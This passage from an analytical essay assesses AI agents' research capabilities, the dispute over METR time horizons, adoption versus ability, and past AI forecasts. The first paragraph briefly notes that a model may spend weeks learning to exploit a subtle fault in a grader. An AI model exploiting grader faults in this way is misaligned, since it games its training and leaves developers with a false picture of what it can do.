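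The second and fourth figures come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which reported on the same update. The fourth is the most relevant to the optimistic argument. Agents succeed in only 29% of attempts to build an environment unaided, so people still do much of this work. That rate could still save a lot of time if researchers can spot the failures quickly, but a subtle fault in a grader is hard to spot, and a model may spend weeks learning to exploit it.

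The table also fits poorly with a simple version of Lee's argument. Agents did worst at writing one kind of software, although software should be the easiest work to simulate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they completed 69% of communication tasks, which in OpenAI's scheme include reporting findings and giving feedback. A status report may be easier to write than code for serving a frontier model. Evidently, ease of simulation is only one of the things that affect what agents can do.

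People still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections from a small group, but they suggest that Codex's part in developing ideas grew within a few months.

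### The dispute over task length

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses the same kind of data to argue against forecasts of rapid progress. He calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's benchmark gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of four hours in early 2026. Extending METR's trend to the newer models gives time horizons 33 times longer than the one he found at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google.

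Part of the gap is because METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, a gap of three or four times would remain.

The size of the gap also depends on the 80% success rate. Some real requests fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks, however short the task. If 15% fail this way, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only on very short tasks. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures for this, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. At a success rate of around 50%, the gap looks smaller. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, while METR's 50% horizon for Mythos was at least 16 hours, or at least four times as long.

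Naam's claim that benchmark horizons overstate how long agents can work reliably on real tasks is well supported. His claim that progress is also much slower than forecast is less well supported, because it relies mainly on the 80% horizon between June and October. That is a short period, and unclear requests strongly affect the 80% horizon.

According to Naam, METR found that Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The published report omits some of the supporting evidence at Anthropic's request. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. If they are right, the third premise explains less of it.

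### Separating ability from adoption

Lee observes that AI has changed professions other than programming surprisingly little. Either models can't yet do much of the work, or they can and organisations have been slow to use them. A law firm may avoid a capable model because of confidentiality rules or because nobody has reorganised the work around it, so we can't judge what the model can do from low use alone.

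Evidence from OpenAI's research department nearly rules out the second explanation. Its median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computation to keep the best coding agents for three months. Reluctance to use agents is therefore unlikely to be the reason they fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks there.

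A hospital or bank could also make this comparison by recording how much suitable work its staff delegate to a model, which measures adoption, and how often the model completes that work without correction, which is closer to a measure of ability. Models score above 85% on GDPval, which suggests that adoption explains part of the delay for tasks that produce a document. For work that depends on dealing with people over weeks or months, there isn't yet enough evidence to separate the effects of adoption and ability.

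### What each side predicted

The table compares several forecasts with the situation in late November 2026. The October 2025 forecasts come from The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025: an AI "research intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the goal, by its own measurements |
| OpenAI, October 2025: a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 | Undecided; people still set priorities and supply most central ideas |
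| *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025: software tasks that take people months by about now | Far ahead of what agents do reliably on real tasks |
| Patel, December 2025: 5 to 10 years to human-level continual learning | Undecided |
| Pachocki, November 2026: a possible rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027 | Undecided; he reports that AI has already contributed to the design of recent models |
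| Lee, November 2026: no takeover of other professions in 2027 like that of software engineering | Undecided |

OpenAI met its first forecast only under a generous definition of "intern". Its system can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Interns normally need help, so the claim is reasonable, but the March 2028 goal requires a system that needs much less help.

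The *AI 2027* forecast missed by the widest margin. Naam estimates the gap between the scenario and real tasks at more than a hundredfold, although *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark times and real ones might differ considerably. Agents would close a hundredfold gap in under two years at the doubling time of about three months that METR estimated in January, or in almost four years at one doubling every seven months, the slowest pace consistent with OpenAI's figures for longer tasks.
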